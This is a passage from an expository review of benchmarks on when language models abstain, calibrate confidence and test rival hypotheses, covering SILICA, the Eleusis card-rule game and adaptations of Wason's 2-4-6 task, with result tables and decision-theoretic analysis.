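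One remaining weakness is that SILICA's prompts list two words and two meanings but leave the reader to infer that the listed order counts as 0 and the swapped order as 1. A model that inferred the opposite would read the facts in the worked example as M = 1, V = 1 and D = 0. Even with correct reasoning, it would then get both questions wrong, abstaining on "helu" and answering the word-order question. Some errors on SILICA may therefore be misreadings of the notation.

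### Results without a reasoning trace

The main test used eight open-weight models: six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model received 1,536 prompts, in one group of eight for each of 192 conditions. The prompts allowed abstention, stated exactly when to abstain, and instructed the models to reason silently and reply only in a fixed format.

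Four of the eight models broke the format too often to give usable results. The other four were all versions of Qwen2.5. (The signals come from unrounded figures.)

| Model | Answer recall | False certainty rate | Decision signal | Payload accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5% | 99.7% | −0.003 | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3% | 45.3% | −0.010 | 49.7% |
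| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 2.5% | +0.005 | 52.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B answered every question and Qwen2.5-32B abstained on almost all of them, but neither distinguished determined questions from underdetermined ones. Across all eight models, the decision signal ranged from −0.010 to +0.017. SmolLM2 had the highest value, and 27% of its replies were invalid.

On the stricter score, the 7B model got 24.9% and the 32B model 49.5%. The formula 1/2 − *a*/4 predicts these scores for models that ignore the evidence and answer different shares of the questions, so the difference is not evidence that larger models do better. Always abstaining would have scored higher than both models.

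Xu and Guan conclude that the models chose between answering and abstaining without considering whether the evidence determined the answer. The payload results suggest a broader failure, because even when the facts determined the answer, the models were right only about half the time, as expected by chance. They seem to have been unable to work through the condition at all, so the test provides little evidence about whether they would recognise underdetermination in a problem they could solve.

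Abstaining may be sensible for a model in that position. Half the questions are determined, and it would get about half of those right, so only about a quarter of its answers would be correct if it answered everything. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, it should always abstain. Qwen2.5-32B almost always abstained, though the results don't show that this was why.

### What a reasoning trace changed

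Xu and Guan then tested a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, with and without a reasoning trace before its final reply. They did the same with the small Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Trace | Decision signal | Payload accuracy | Complete groups | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | No | −0.005 | 48.9% | 0 of 192 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | +0.431 | 87.8% | 11 of 192 | 5,427 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | −0.001 | 44.9% | 0 of 192 | 19 |
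| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | +0.029 | 44.7% | 0 of 192 | 3,868 |

(Tokens are the word fragments in which models produce text.)

The large model did better than the small models only with a trace. The improvement appeared in all four of the benchmark's families of conditions, with signals from 0.354 to 0.479. But the published scores imply that the model still answered about 29% of the underdetermined questions and only about 72% of the determined ones.

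Completing only 11 groups makes the result look worse than it is, because a model completes a group only if all eight replies are correct. Qwen3-235B was right on 67.1% of individual questions. If its errors were independent, it would complete a group with probability 0.671⁸, or about 4%. That is about eight of the 192 groups, so 11 is close to the expected number. For the same reason, a score of zero complete groups adds little to the other results for the silent models. A model that chose at random whether to answer, answering half the time and getting half its answers to the determined questions right, would complete about one group in 4,000.

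The small model wrote almost as much as the large one but gained very little. Its signal of 0.029 could be due to chance, and its payload accuracy did not improve. Some small models also failed to finish their reasoning. For example, Qwen3.5-0.8B did not finish its trace on 28.8% of questions, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens, whereas Qwen3-235B always did. A trace seems to help only if the model can do the reasoning correctly.

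The result for the large model also comes from a single compressed version, which may be weaker than the full model. Reasoning traces do not always help with abstention. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which covers 13 models, reports that thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average when models had no retrieved documents to consult. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models abstained less reliably than their ordinary counterparts.

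 SILICA tells the model exactly which check to perform, so a trace mainly provides room to perform it.

### Rewording the prompt

Xu and Guan also tried three changes to the prompt on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The first let the models write out their working, although neither had special training in reasoning. The second removed nonessential material, which shortened the main message by about a quarter. The third replaced the instruction to go through all 256 languages with the quicker method of finding which branch of the condition applies, and therefore which question it settles.

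| Prompt | 14B answer recall | 14B decision signal | 32B answer recall | 32B decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.6% | +0.004 | 2.5% | +0.003 |
| Visible working | 73.0% | −0.007 | 84.5% | +0.009 |
| Shortened | 20.3% | −0.005 | 14.6% | +0.013 |
| Quicker method | 8.5% | +0.003 | 1.0% | +0.001 |

The changes had a large effect on how often the models answered, but almost none on how well they chose which questions to answer. The quicker method cut the 14B model's false certainty rate on underdetermined questions from about 46% to about 8%, but the rate at which it answered determined questions fell by almost exactly the same amount. A test of abstention therefore needs both kinds of question, because underdetermined questions alone would have shown only the drop in false certainty.

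The failure of the quicker method is evidence about why the silent models did so badly. Going through every language takes a median of 5,632 logical operations per question, which is a lot to do without writing anything down. But Xu and Guan calculate that the decision never needs more than four operations on the three known features. In the worked example, checking that M = V and that D = 1 is enough. They infer that the models did not fail for lack of computation.

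That inference is slightly too strong. The four operations are enough only for someone who has already simplified the condition, and the prompt presents it as long, nested code. The quicker method gave the models instructions on what to look for but left the code unchanged, so they still had to work through it silently.

### What a high score would show

Even a perfect score on SILICA would not show that a model can come up with the possible rules itself. The prompt lists them and explains how to eliminate them, so the model only has to carry out the check. A person who types 2→4 and asks about 3 provides no such list, so the model has to think of doubling, squaring and adding 2.

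*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested that ability more directly. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 proposed explanations for a set of observations, and a program listed every explanation that fitted. In one task, the models saw a stack of blocks from above and had to propose three-dimensional arrangements that would look the same from that angle. The models often proposed valid explanations, but as the number of possible explanations grew, they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of them.

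As with repeated answers, drawing more samples helps little when a model strongly favours a few explanations. Chen and colleagues show that if K favourites have a combined probability of α, then N independent samples will contain on average at most

K + N(1 − α)

different valid explanations. With three favourites at a combined 99%, a hundred samples would be expected to produce no more than four. A model can still abstain correctly if two of its favourites disagree on the question.

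SILICA also doesn't test near-agreement. When the 16 languages disagree, they always split 8 to 8, because the condition leaves the feature in question completely free. If all 16 are equally likely, the best answer therefore has a probability of either 100% or 50%. A model that answers whenever it is at least 90% confident would make every decision correctly, even if it could not recognize that an answer was underdetermined. Questions on which 15 languages agreed and one did not would distinguish this model from El-Yaniv and Wiener's policy, since the model would answer and the policy would abstain.

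### Evidence on newer models

Xu and Guan report no results for the leading proprietary models, and the four usable silent results come from a model family released in 2024. The closest evidence on newer models is in *Not What You Meant* (2026), in which Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on logical rules with more than one consistent outcome.

Suppose A is true if B is not, and B is true if A is not. Then either A or B could be the true one. If C follows only from A, it is true in one case and false in the other. If C follows from A and also from B, it is true in both cases. Bao and colleagues built longer problems of this kind and offered three replies, "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "cannot be determined". In one part of the experiment, they did not tell the models how to treat such circular rules. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model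 replied "cannot be determined".

| Model | No loop | Outcomes agree | Outcomes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| o4-mini | 18 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 20 | 8 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 22 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama3-8B | 11 | 7 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol matched the cautious policy exactly, without being instructed to follow it. If the first two columns count as determined questions and the third as underdetermined, both models have a decision signal of 1. Llama3-8B gave a definite answer to 42 of the 60 determined questions and 28 of the 30 underdetermined ones, so its signal is about −0.23. But Bao and colleagues did not set correct answers for this part of the experiment, and some of the "cannot be determined" replies in the first column may come from a reasonable reluctance to treat an unproved statement as false.

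Given these results, current models might not fail SILICA as Qwen2.5 did. However, the results do not show how the same models would handle few-shot examples, because the prompts stated the rules outright and listed "cannot be determined" as a possible reply.

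## Eleusis: confidence in a guessed card rule

SILICA's prompts list every possible rule, and each question gets a single reply. In the card game Eleusis, designed by Robert Abbott in the 1950s, players have to come up with possible rules themselves and can wait for more evidence if they are unsure. One player invents a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others try to work it out by playing cards and seeing which ones the first player accepts. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) turned the game into a single-player test of language models for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

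The test has 26 secret rules. Some concern only the card itself, such as "only aces" or "only ranks 5 to 9". Others depend on the cards already accepted, such as "colours must alternate". Each model plays every rule three times, with a different random seed changing the deal each time, for 78 rounds in all. It holds twelve cards from two ordinary decks. On each turn it plays one card and is told whether the rule allows that card. It must also state its current best hypothesis about the rule, give its confidence in that hypothesis from 0 to 10 (7 means a 70% chance of being right), and choose whether to make a formal guess.

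A round lasts at most 30 turns, and the score is

31 − turns elapsed − 2 × wrong guesses.

A model that guesses right on turn 10 after one wrong guess scores 31 − 10 − 2 = 19. If the score falls to zero, the round ends. A model can always abstain by not guessing. It loses a point for each turn it waits but gets another card, so abstaining is closer to asking for another example than to declining to answer.

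Louapre's February 2026 version covered 12 models. Hugging Face later added GPT 5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, bringing the total to 15, though the abstract still gives 12. The new total counts Gemini 3 Flash twice, with low and high reasoning effort, so there are 14 distinct models.

### Which guesses count as right

People can phrase one rule in many ways, so the benchmark compares which cards the guessed rule and the secret rule allow. Another language model translates the guess into Python code. A program then plays out 100 random continuations from the current position, each up to 40 turns long, and checks all 52 cards at every step. The guess counts as right only if it agrees with the secret rule in every check.

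Suppose the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first accepted card is red. Every later accepted card must then also be red, so a model that guesses "red cards only" will predict every result after that correctly. Both rules remain in the version space, but no card the model could play would distinguish them, so it would be unfair to mark the guess wrong.

This scoring makes some rules easier than others. If the secret rule is "spades only", a model can also succeed with "same suit as the previous card" once it has played a spade. "No spades" has no equally obvious substitute. The average score was 25 for "spades only" and 20 for "no spades". Louapre suggests that models may be biased between two rules that should be equally hard, but part of the difference could come from the scoring.

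A guessed rule that fits every card so far still counts as wrong if it would fail on a later card. For example, if the game has accepted 2♥, 7♦ and 4♥ and rejected 9♣, "red cards only" fits, but so does "red cards up to 7". To be right, a model must either rule out the alternatives or choose well among the rules that still fit. A model that overlooks the alternatives will therefore tend to be overconfident.

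### Stated confidence and success

Whenever a model gave a confidence of 5 or more, the benchmark tested its current rule, even if the model had chosen not to guess. Most models were badly overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rules were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT 5.2 Pro was the best calibrated. At high confidence, its success rate was close to its stated confidence, and at 80% and 90% it was slightly underconfident. GPT 5.2 came next, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 were clearly overconfident despite their high scores.

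The benchmark did not test guessed rules with a confidence below 5, so these results don't show whether low confidence was accurate. This matters for abstention because low confidence is the proper response early in a round, when the few cards played fit many rules. It would be sensible for a model to report a confidence of 2 after one card and wait, but the calibration results would not include that turn.

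The percentages also count turns rather than rounds, so 20% is not the share of rounds in which an 80%-confident model was right. A round ends when the model guesses the right rule, so a right rule usually contributes few turns, while a stuck model can contribute wrong rules until turn 30. In Louapre's version, models found "only red cards" in every round but found the hardest rule, in which ranks come in pairs, in only 8% of rounds. A few hard rules may therefore account for many of the failures behind the 20% figure. Even so, a calibrated player would become less confident after several of its rules had failed.

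Some wrong rules contradict the cards already accepted, so overlooking rivals is not the only cause of error. In one round with the paired-ranks rule, the game had accepted 6♠ 6♦ 9♠ 9♦ 7♠ 7♦ 9♠. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed that ranks match in pairs, that spades alternate with diamonds, and that each rank can appear only twice. Louapre uses this as an example of needless complication. That description suits the condition about suits, which fits all seven cards by accident and which Haiku could have tested by playing a nine of hearts. But the three nines already accepted contradict the limit of two per rank, so Haiku could have rejected that limit by rereading the cards.

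The calibration results combine both faults, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from ignoring other rules that fit. Some models often added extra conditions. The code for GPT OSS 120B's typical guess was about a third more complex than the code for the secret rule. For most of the other models, the median guess was about as complex as the secret rule, though individual guesses varied widely.

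### When to guess

Louapre works out when a calibrated model should guess by comparing a guess now with a guess one turn later. If the rule is right, guessing now saves 1 point. If it is wrong, guessing now costs 2. With a probability p of being right, the expected gain is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

which is positive when p is above 2/3. This is the general threshold for answering, c/(g + c), with g = 1 and c = 2.

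The calculation assumes that waiting one turn avoids the penalty whenever the rule is wrong. In other words, the next card must expose the mistake, or at least stop the model from guessing the same rule on the next turn. Often it won't. Suppose the next card exposes a wrong rule with probability r, and the model will guess on the next turn unless that happens. Waiting then saves the 2 points only with probability r, so the model should guess now if

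p > 2r/(1 + 2r).

| Chance that the next card exposes a wrong rule | Guess now if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 0% | 0% |

The model's hand limits which tests it can make. If it wants to know how the rule treats aces, for instance, it needs an ace, and about 36% of twelve-card hands from two full decks contain none. (Whether models choose the most useful card they hold is a separate question, which the benchmark does not analyse and which the 2-4-6 task addresses.)

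The table might suggest that models should guess much more freely than the 2/3 threshold allows, but it considers only one turn of waiting. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, the next card cannot test its rule, and the card after that will settle the matter. Waiting one turn gains nothing, so the table favours guessing now. But waiting two turns costs 2 points if the rule is right and saves 2 if it is wrong. Compared with that plan, guessing now gains

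0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8 points.

A wrong guess would reveal the error a turn sooner, but even if that is worth a whole point, the result is still −0.1, so the model should wait for both cards.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on when to stop collecting evidence, covers this kind of comparison in general. A one-stage look-ahead rule stops when stopping now is at least as good, on average, as continuing for exactly one more stage. The chapter proves that this rule is optimal for problems with a fixed last stage if, once its condition for stopping is met, that condition stays met whatever happens next. Otherwise the rule may stop too early. Eleusis doesn't meet this requirement, because a single rejected card can refute a card rule that the model was 90% sure of. A wrong guess also doesn't end the game, whereas stopping ends the problem in the chapter. So 2/3 is a reasonable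 reference point, but it isn't proven to be the best policy for every turn.

### Confidence and the decision to guess

For an overconfident model, following the 2/3 threshold would be a mistake. If a model states 80% and is right 20% of the time, each guess at that level changes its score by an average of

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4 points

on Louapre's assumptions about waiting.

Most models guessed less readily than the 2/3 threshold called for, which partly protected them from wrong guesses. They often guessed at a confidence of 8 but rarely below that. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash with low reasoning effort guessed almost only at 9 or 10. Gemini guessed only a third of the time at 9, where a calibrated model should always guess. Claude Haiku 4.5, which often guessed at 7, followed the threshold more closely than the others, but it was too overconfident to benefit.

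Hugging Face measures the results of these habits by counting wrong guesses per round and turns on which a model already had the right rule but did not guess it. Each wrong guess lowers the score by 2 points, and each such turn lowers it by 1.

| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Points lost to wrong guesses | Turns waited with the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 0.26 | 4.6 |
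| GPT 5.2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | about 1 | about 2 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

GPT 5.2 Pro made only about ten wrong guesses in 78 rounds. It eventually found the rule in 97% of rounds, the highest rate of any model, but ranked fifth by average score. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 17.3 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0.

The waiting figure of 4.6 turns overstates GPT 5.2 Pro's mistake because it relies on hindsight. A model that is 50% sure of its rule is below the 2/3 threshold and should usually wait, even though its rule will turn out to be right half the time, so some of the waiting was probably justified. But when GPT 5.2 Pro stated 80% or 90% confidence, it was right slightly more often than that, so any waiting at those levels looks like real over-abstention.

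Hugging Face also suggests that the best number of wrong guesses is about 0.5 per round, because that balances the points lost by guessing wrongly against those lost by waiting. But a model scores best when the sum of the two losses is smallest, and they need not be equal at that point. A model that rarely has to wait long for decisive evidence, for example, may do best by making almost no wrong guesses.

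### The score without penalties

Louapre rescored the same games to separate finding rules from deciding when to guess. In the "no-stakes" version, a model succeeds as soon as its current rule is right, even if it hasn't formally guessed, and wrong rules carry no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5's average rises from 17.0 to 20.5 under this scoring, so it lost about 3.5 points per round through its decisions about when to guess.

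The loss was less than 3 points for Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash with low effort. For GPT 5.2 Pro it was more than 6, mostly because of waiting. In Louapre's original version, GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest losses, both above 4 points. GPT 5.2 waited too long, while Haiku made many wrong guesses, so the size of the loss alone doesn't show whether a model should guess more or less often.

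The no-stakes score can also overstate how well a model finds rules. It gives full credit to a model that happens to state the right rule on turn 4, drops it on turn 5 and returns to it on turn 15. This may help explain why GPT 5.2 Pro's loss of more than 6 points exceeds the roughly 4.9 points in the table. The models played these games with penalties for wrong guesses, so the rescored results do not show how they would have played without those penalties.

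All of these scores are also very noisy because each model played only three rounds per rule, and the 26 handwritten rules cover only a small part of the possible rules. No people played the benchmark, so it isn't clear whether an average of 17 is good. Hugging Face used only one prompt, and models might time their guesses better if they were told about their overconfidence.

### Why waiting may be easier than refusing

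The restraint that models showed in Eleusis is not typical of tests with penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer that varied from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or 91%.

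The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. That is far below the threshold for answering, yet its choice to answer or abstain matched the threshold on only 26% of questions. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to its stated confidence afterwards, its average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, improved from −0.54 to −0.09.

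GPT-5-mini held back much more in Eleusis, where Hugging Face places it between the cautious and the reckless models. One likely reason is that a model that waits in Eleusis gets another card and can still guess later, whereas abstaining on an exam question is final and can earn nothing. Models may be more willing to delay an answer than to abstain, though no experiment here compares the two on the same problems.

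The same remedy would also affect models differently in Eleusis. If a program automatically submitted a model's guess once its stated confidence passed 2/3, GPT 5.2 Pro would probably gain points, because its confidence is accurate and it loses points mainly by waiting. Models that are right 20% of the time when they state 80% confidence would lose points unless the program first corrected their confidence.

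### Confidence as readiness to commit

The models may be overconfident because the number they state is only partly an estimate of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this idea on factual and academic questions. A model answered a question and then, in a separate request, stated its confidence in the answer. It was told only afterwards that it could either commit to the answer, which would go to a user, or abstain, so it could not have adjusted its stated confidence to fit that choice.

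Kumaran then measured how well the stated confidence predicted the decision to abstain and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Both measures use AUROC (0.5 is chance), and the difference between them is

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for being right.

A positive gap means that confidence predicts what the model will do more accurately than it predicts whether the model is right. The gap averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. Among four reasoning models tested on four question sets, it was positive in 15 of 16 cases. Three of those models, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT OSS 120B, also played Eleusis.

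A gap on its own is weak evidence, as Kumaran recognises. Suppose a model roughly estimates its chance of being right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 60%. The estimate would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly, so there would be a large gap even though the number was nothing but an estimate of being right.

To test this alternative, Kumaran used the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option as a separate measure of its evidence. In four models answering without a reasoning trace, this probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and its own gap was close to zero. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that this probability could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49. If stated confidence were only a rough estimate of being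 right, the remainder should have been noise.

The internal activity of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave similar results. A simple classifier applied to this activity right after the model answered, before it was told it could abstain, predicted whether it would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A classifier for whether the answer was right reached only 0.66. The abstention rate changed when Kumaran altered the activity along a direction specific to stated confidence, so the link between confidence and abstention is at least partly causal.

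The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, which matter most for Eleusis. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the probability of its final answer is a poor measure of its uncertainty. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. So for these models, the claim that confidence reflects more than an estimate of being right depends more on the gap.

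If the explanation applies to Eleusis, a confidence of 8 would partly mean "nearly ready to guess this rule", which would make it less surprising that such rules are often wrong. The explanation would also fit how models guess more often as their stated confidence rises, even when that confidence predicts success poorly. But GPT 5.2 Pro doesn't fit well, since its high confidence was accurate and it still held back from guessing. Gemini 3 Flash with low effort doesn't fit well either, since it usually declined to guess at a confidence of 9.

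Kumaran tested answers to questions rather than rules inferred from examples, so the link to Eleusis is still a conjecture. The Eleusis games could test it, because for every turn with a confidence of at least 5, the benchmark has the stated confidence, the decision to guess and whether the rule was right. That is enough to calculate a decision–truth gap. But the gap might be too large, because a model in Eleusis states its confidence and decides whether to guess in the same reply, and may make the two agree.

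## The 2-4-6 task: prompting models to test rival rules

The Eleusis benchmark measures when a model commits to a rule but does not analyse whether the model plays the most informative cards. Since 1960, psychologists have studied how people choose tests for a possible rule. In their best-known puzzle, a player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule and proposes other sets of three numbers, called triples, to work out the rule. Researchers have since adapted the puzzle for language models and tried prompts that might make the models test rival rules.

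### Wason's experiment

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave the 2-4-6 task to 29 psychology students. They wrote down triples with a reason for each, and he told them whether each triple fitted his rule, which was "three numbers in increasing order". He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt "highly confident", so they could hold back until the session ended at 45 minutes.

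Six students were right the first time they announced a rule. One never announced a rule, and the other 22 began with a wrong one, most often that the numbers go up by two. Those 22 had tried fewer than four triples on average, and the six had tried eight. One student, who eventually gave up, tested 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, then wrote that "these numbers can hardly have any other connection, unless it is very remote". All three triples also fit the true rule, that the numbers increase, so they could not distinguish it from hers.

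Wason divided the number of each student's triples that conflicted with the reasons they had given by the number that agreed. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students and 0.24 for the 22. Wason concluded that very few people spontaneously test their beliefs by trying to refute them. The tendency not to do so is now usually called confirmation bias.

Wason considered another explanation for the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule. They may have assumed that only one rule could fit 2-4-6, because number-series puzzles normally have one right continuation. Ten of the 13 did find the right rule at their next announcement, once they knew that their first was wrong.

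### When a fitting triple can refute a guess

A positive test is a triple that the player's current guess says will fit, and a negative test is one that the guess says will not. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that positive tests can also prove a guess wrong. It depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Suppose the guess is "increasing by two":

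| True rule | Positive test that refutes the guess | Negative test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | None exists | 2-4-7 fits |
| Three even numbers | 1-3-5 does not fit | 4-6-2 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5 does not fit | None exists |

Wason's rule falls in the top row, where the guess is too narrow and positive tests can't show that it is wrong. The same is true of negative tests when the guess is too broad, as in the bottom row.

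Klayman and Ha also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess of about the right size. Let the true rule and the guess each cover a share p of all triples. The guess then wrongly includes exactly as many triples as it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included ones lie among the share p that positive tests draw on, and the wrongly omitted ones lie among the remaining 1 − p, so

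chance that a negative test refutes ÷ chance that a positive test refutes = p/(1 − p).

"Increasing numbers" covers about one triple in six, which makes the quotient 1/5. A positive test would therefore be five times as likely as a negative test to expose a wrong guess that covers the same share of triples. The example 2-4-6 is misleading because it suggests guesses that cover far fewer triples than the true rule. Players can't know this at the start, so preferring positive tests is often reasonable.

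### The puzzle for language models

*Failing to Falsify* turned the puzzle into a larger test of 80 episodes, using rules about triples of whole numbers from −99 to 100. Each episode started from a triple that fits four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits the rules "all prime", "all positive", "never increasing" and "at least one prime". The researchers used 20 starting triples and played each one four times, with a different rule hidden each time.

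A player who knew the four rules could find the right one with two tests. The triple 8-6-4 fits "all positive" and "never increases" but neither rule about primes, and a second triple can then distinguish the two remaining rules. The models did not see the list and had to think of the rules themselves.

Each episode had 45 rounds. In each round, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. It got no feedback on its guesses and no penalty for wrong ones. An episode counted as solved if another model judged that any guess meant the same as the hidden rule. The model had to state a rule every round, so it could not reply that several rules still fitted.

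The researchers tested eight models in eleven settings, running three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 both with and without a reasoning trace. They measured the ratio of negative ("incompatible") to positive ("compatible") tests.

| Model | Episodes solved, without trace → with trace | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% → 21% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 34% | 0.72 → 0.19 |
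| Qwen3-32B | 33% → 41% | 0.50 → 0.14 |

The trace helped all three models find rules, although a smaller share of their tests were negative with it. The improvement therefore did not come from a greater tendency to test outside the current guess. The trace may have helped the models invent rules or interpret earlier answers. Across the eleven settings and the different prompts, however, a higher ratio of negative to positive tests was associated with more solved episodes.

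These ratios are not comparable with Wason's 1.79 and 0.24, because Wason checked each reason against all the later triples, while *Failing to Falsify* checks each triple against only the latest guess. A low ratio also does not always indicate poor testing. For example, one of the hidden rules, "all cube numbers", covers only about one triple in 11,000. A model that starts from −27, 8, 27 and guesses "increasing numbers" can refute that guess with the positive test 1-2-3. The researchers acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but say that their own hidden rules are generally broad.

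### Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal

The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. Their sample games start from 12, −36, −36. The hidden rule is "all numbers are even", and the model's guess is "the second and third numbers are equal". With the ordinary prompt, the sample player tests 2-4-4 and 4-6-6. Both fit the hidden rule and the guess, so the guess stays the same.

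Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triple that is opposite in that respect, and test it. Here the feature is that two numbers are equal, so the model tests 2-4-6, where they differ. That triple fits the hidden rule, which shows that equality is not required. (The sample game in the paper's appendix mistakenly gives the answer as "no".)

Dual-Goal labels triples "DAX" if they fit the hidden rule and "MED" if they don't, and requires the model to state a rule for each label. In the sample game, the model's first rules are that DAX triples have equal second and third numbers and MED triples do not. It tests 2-4-6, which should be MED under these rules, but the reply is DAX. It then changes its DAX rule to "all even" and tests 2-4-5, which is MED, as the new rule predicts.

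Dual-Goal contains no advice about refuting anything. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which people given the DAX and MED labels made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet solved Wason's puzzle far more often. Participants treated the labels as two rules and looked for examples of each. An example they expected to fit MED was also a negative test of the DAX rule, so they gathered the evidence they needed without trying to prove themselves wrong.

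In an earlier pilot experiment called Numberwang, repeatedly telling models to try to falsify their guesses had little effect. For each of ten rules, the experiment gave 11 models three lists of whole numbers that fitted the rule. On average they found 11% of the rules, and the best, a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found four. The models did not consistently try to falsify their guesses, and some added exceptions to a failed rule instead of dropping it.

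### Where the improvement came from

According to the abstract of *Failing to Falsify*, the prompts raised the share of rules found from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match the averages across the two prompts for the six settings with a reasoning trace. Across all eleven settings, the published results show a smaller rise, from 32% to 39%. The table separates rules that the models named immediately from rules they found after at least one test.

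| Setting and prompt | Right at first guess | Found after testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trace, ordinary prompt | 10.6% | 31.7% | 42.3% |
| With trace, Think-in-Opposites | 8.5% | 46.1% | 54.6% |
| With trace, Dual-Goal | 10.4% | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Without trace, ordinary prompt | 11.5% | 7.3% | 18.8% |
| Without trace, Think-in-Opposites | 10.5% | 14.5% | 25.0% |
| Without trace, Dual-Goal | 8.3% | 4.5% | 12.8% |

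With a trace, each prompt raised the share of rules found after testing by about 15 points but did not raise the share found on the first guess, as expected if the prompts improved the testing. Without a trace, Think-in-Opposites doubled the small share of rules found after testing, although the ratio of negative to positive tests did not change significantly.

Models without a trace did worse with Dual-Goal, and about half of the drop was in first guesses. Poor testing cannot explain that half, because the models made those guesses before any test. Having to state two rules in a fixed format may have distracted them. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of episodes with the ordinary prompt and 10% with Dual-Goal, and all its successes with Dual-Goal were first guesses. GPT-4o succeeded only on first guesses even with the ordinary prompt. It found the rule that way in nine episodes and never found it in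 the other 71, despite 45 tests in each.

The kind of rule matters too. These are averages over the six settings with a trace:

| Kind of rule | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order or relative size | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd or even | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Positive or negative | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Other number properties | 65% | 71% | 57% |

The effects of Think-in-Opposites do not seem concentrated in one kind of rule. The researchers say the same of Dual-Goal, but most of its improvement came from rules such as "all positive", and it did slightly worse than the ordinary prompt on rules such as primes and cubes. Perhaps a model that has to describe the triples that don't fit is more likely to think of changing a sign. Statistical tests show that chance is very unlikely to explain the overall gains with a trace on these 80 episodes. But the episodes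 use only 16 rules, and Dual-Goal could look much better or much worse with a different mixture.

Some of the gain may also come from longer reasoning. Across the five settings where the researchers report the length of the reasoning trace, the average rose from about 1,200 tokens a turn to about 1,400 with Think-in-Opposites and 1,660 with Dual-Goal. Length can't explain all of the gain, since the open model QwQ-32B went from 50% to 59% with Think-in-Opposites while writing less.

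The researchers also checked how well models choose tests when they don't have to think of the rules themselves. They gave the three Qwen3 models, with traces, a list of 12 rules that fitted the starting triple, told them that all 12 were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 16 possibilities, so well-chosen tests could in principle identify the rule in most games.

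| Model | Success, ordinary prompt → Think-in-Opposites | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% → 78% | 0.55 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79% → 79% | 0.87 → 1.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% → 79% | 1.00 → 2.05 |

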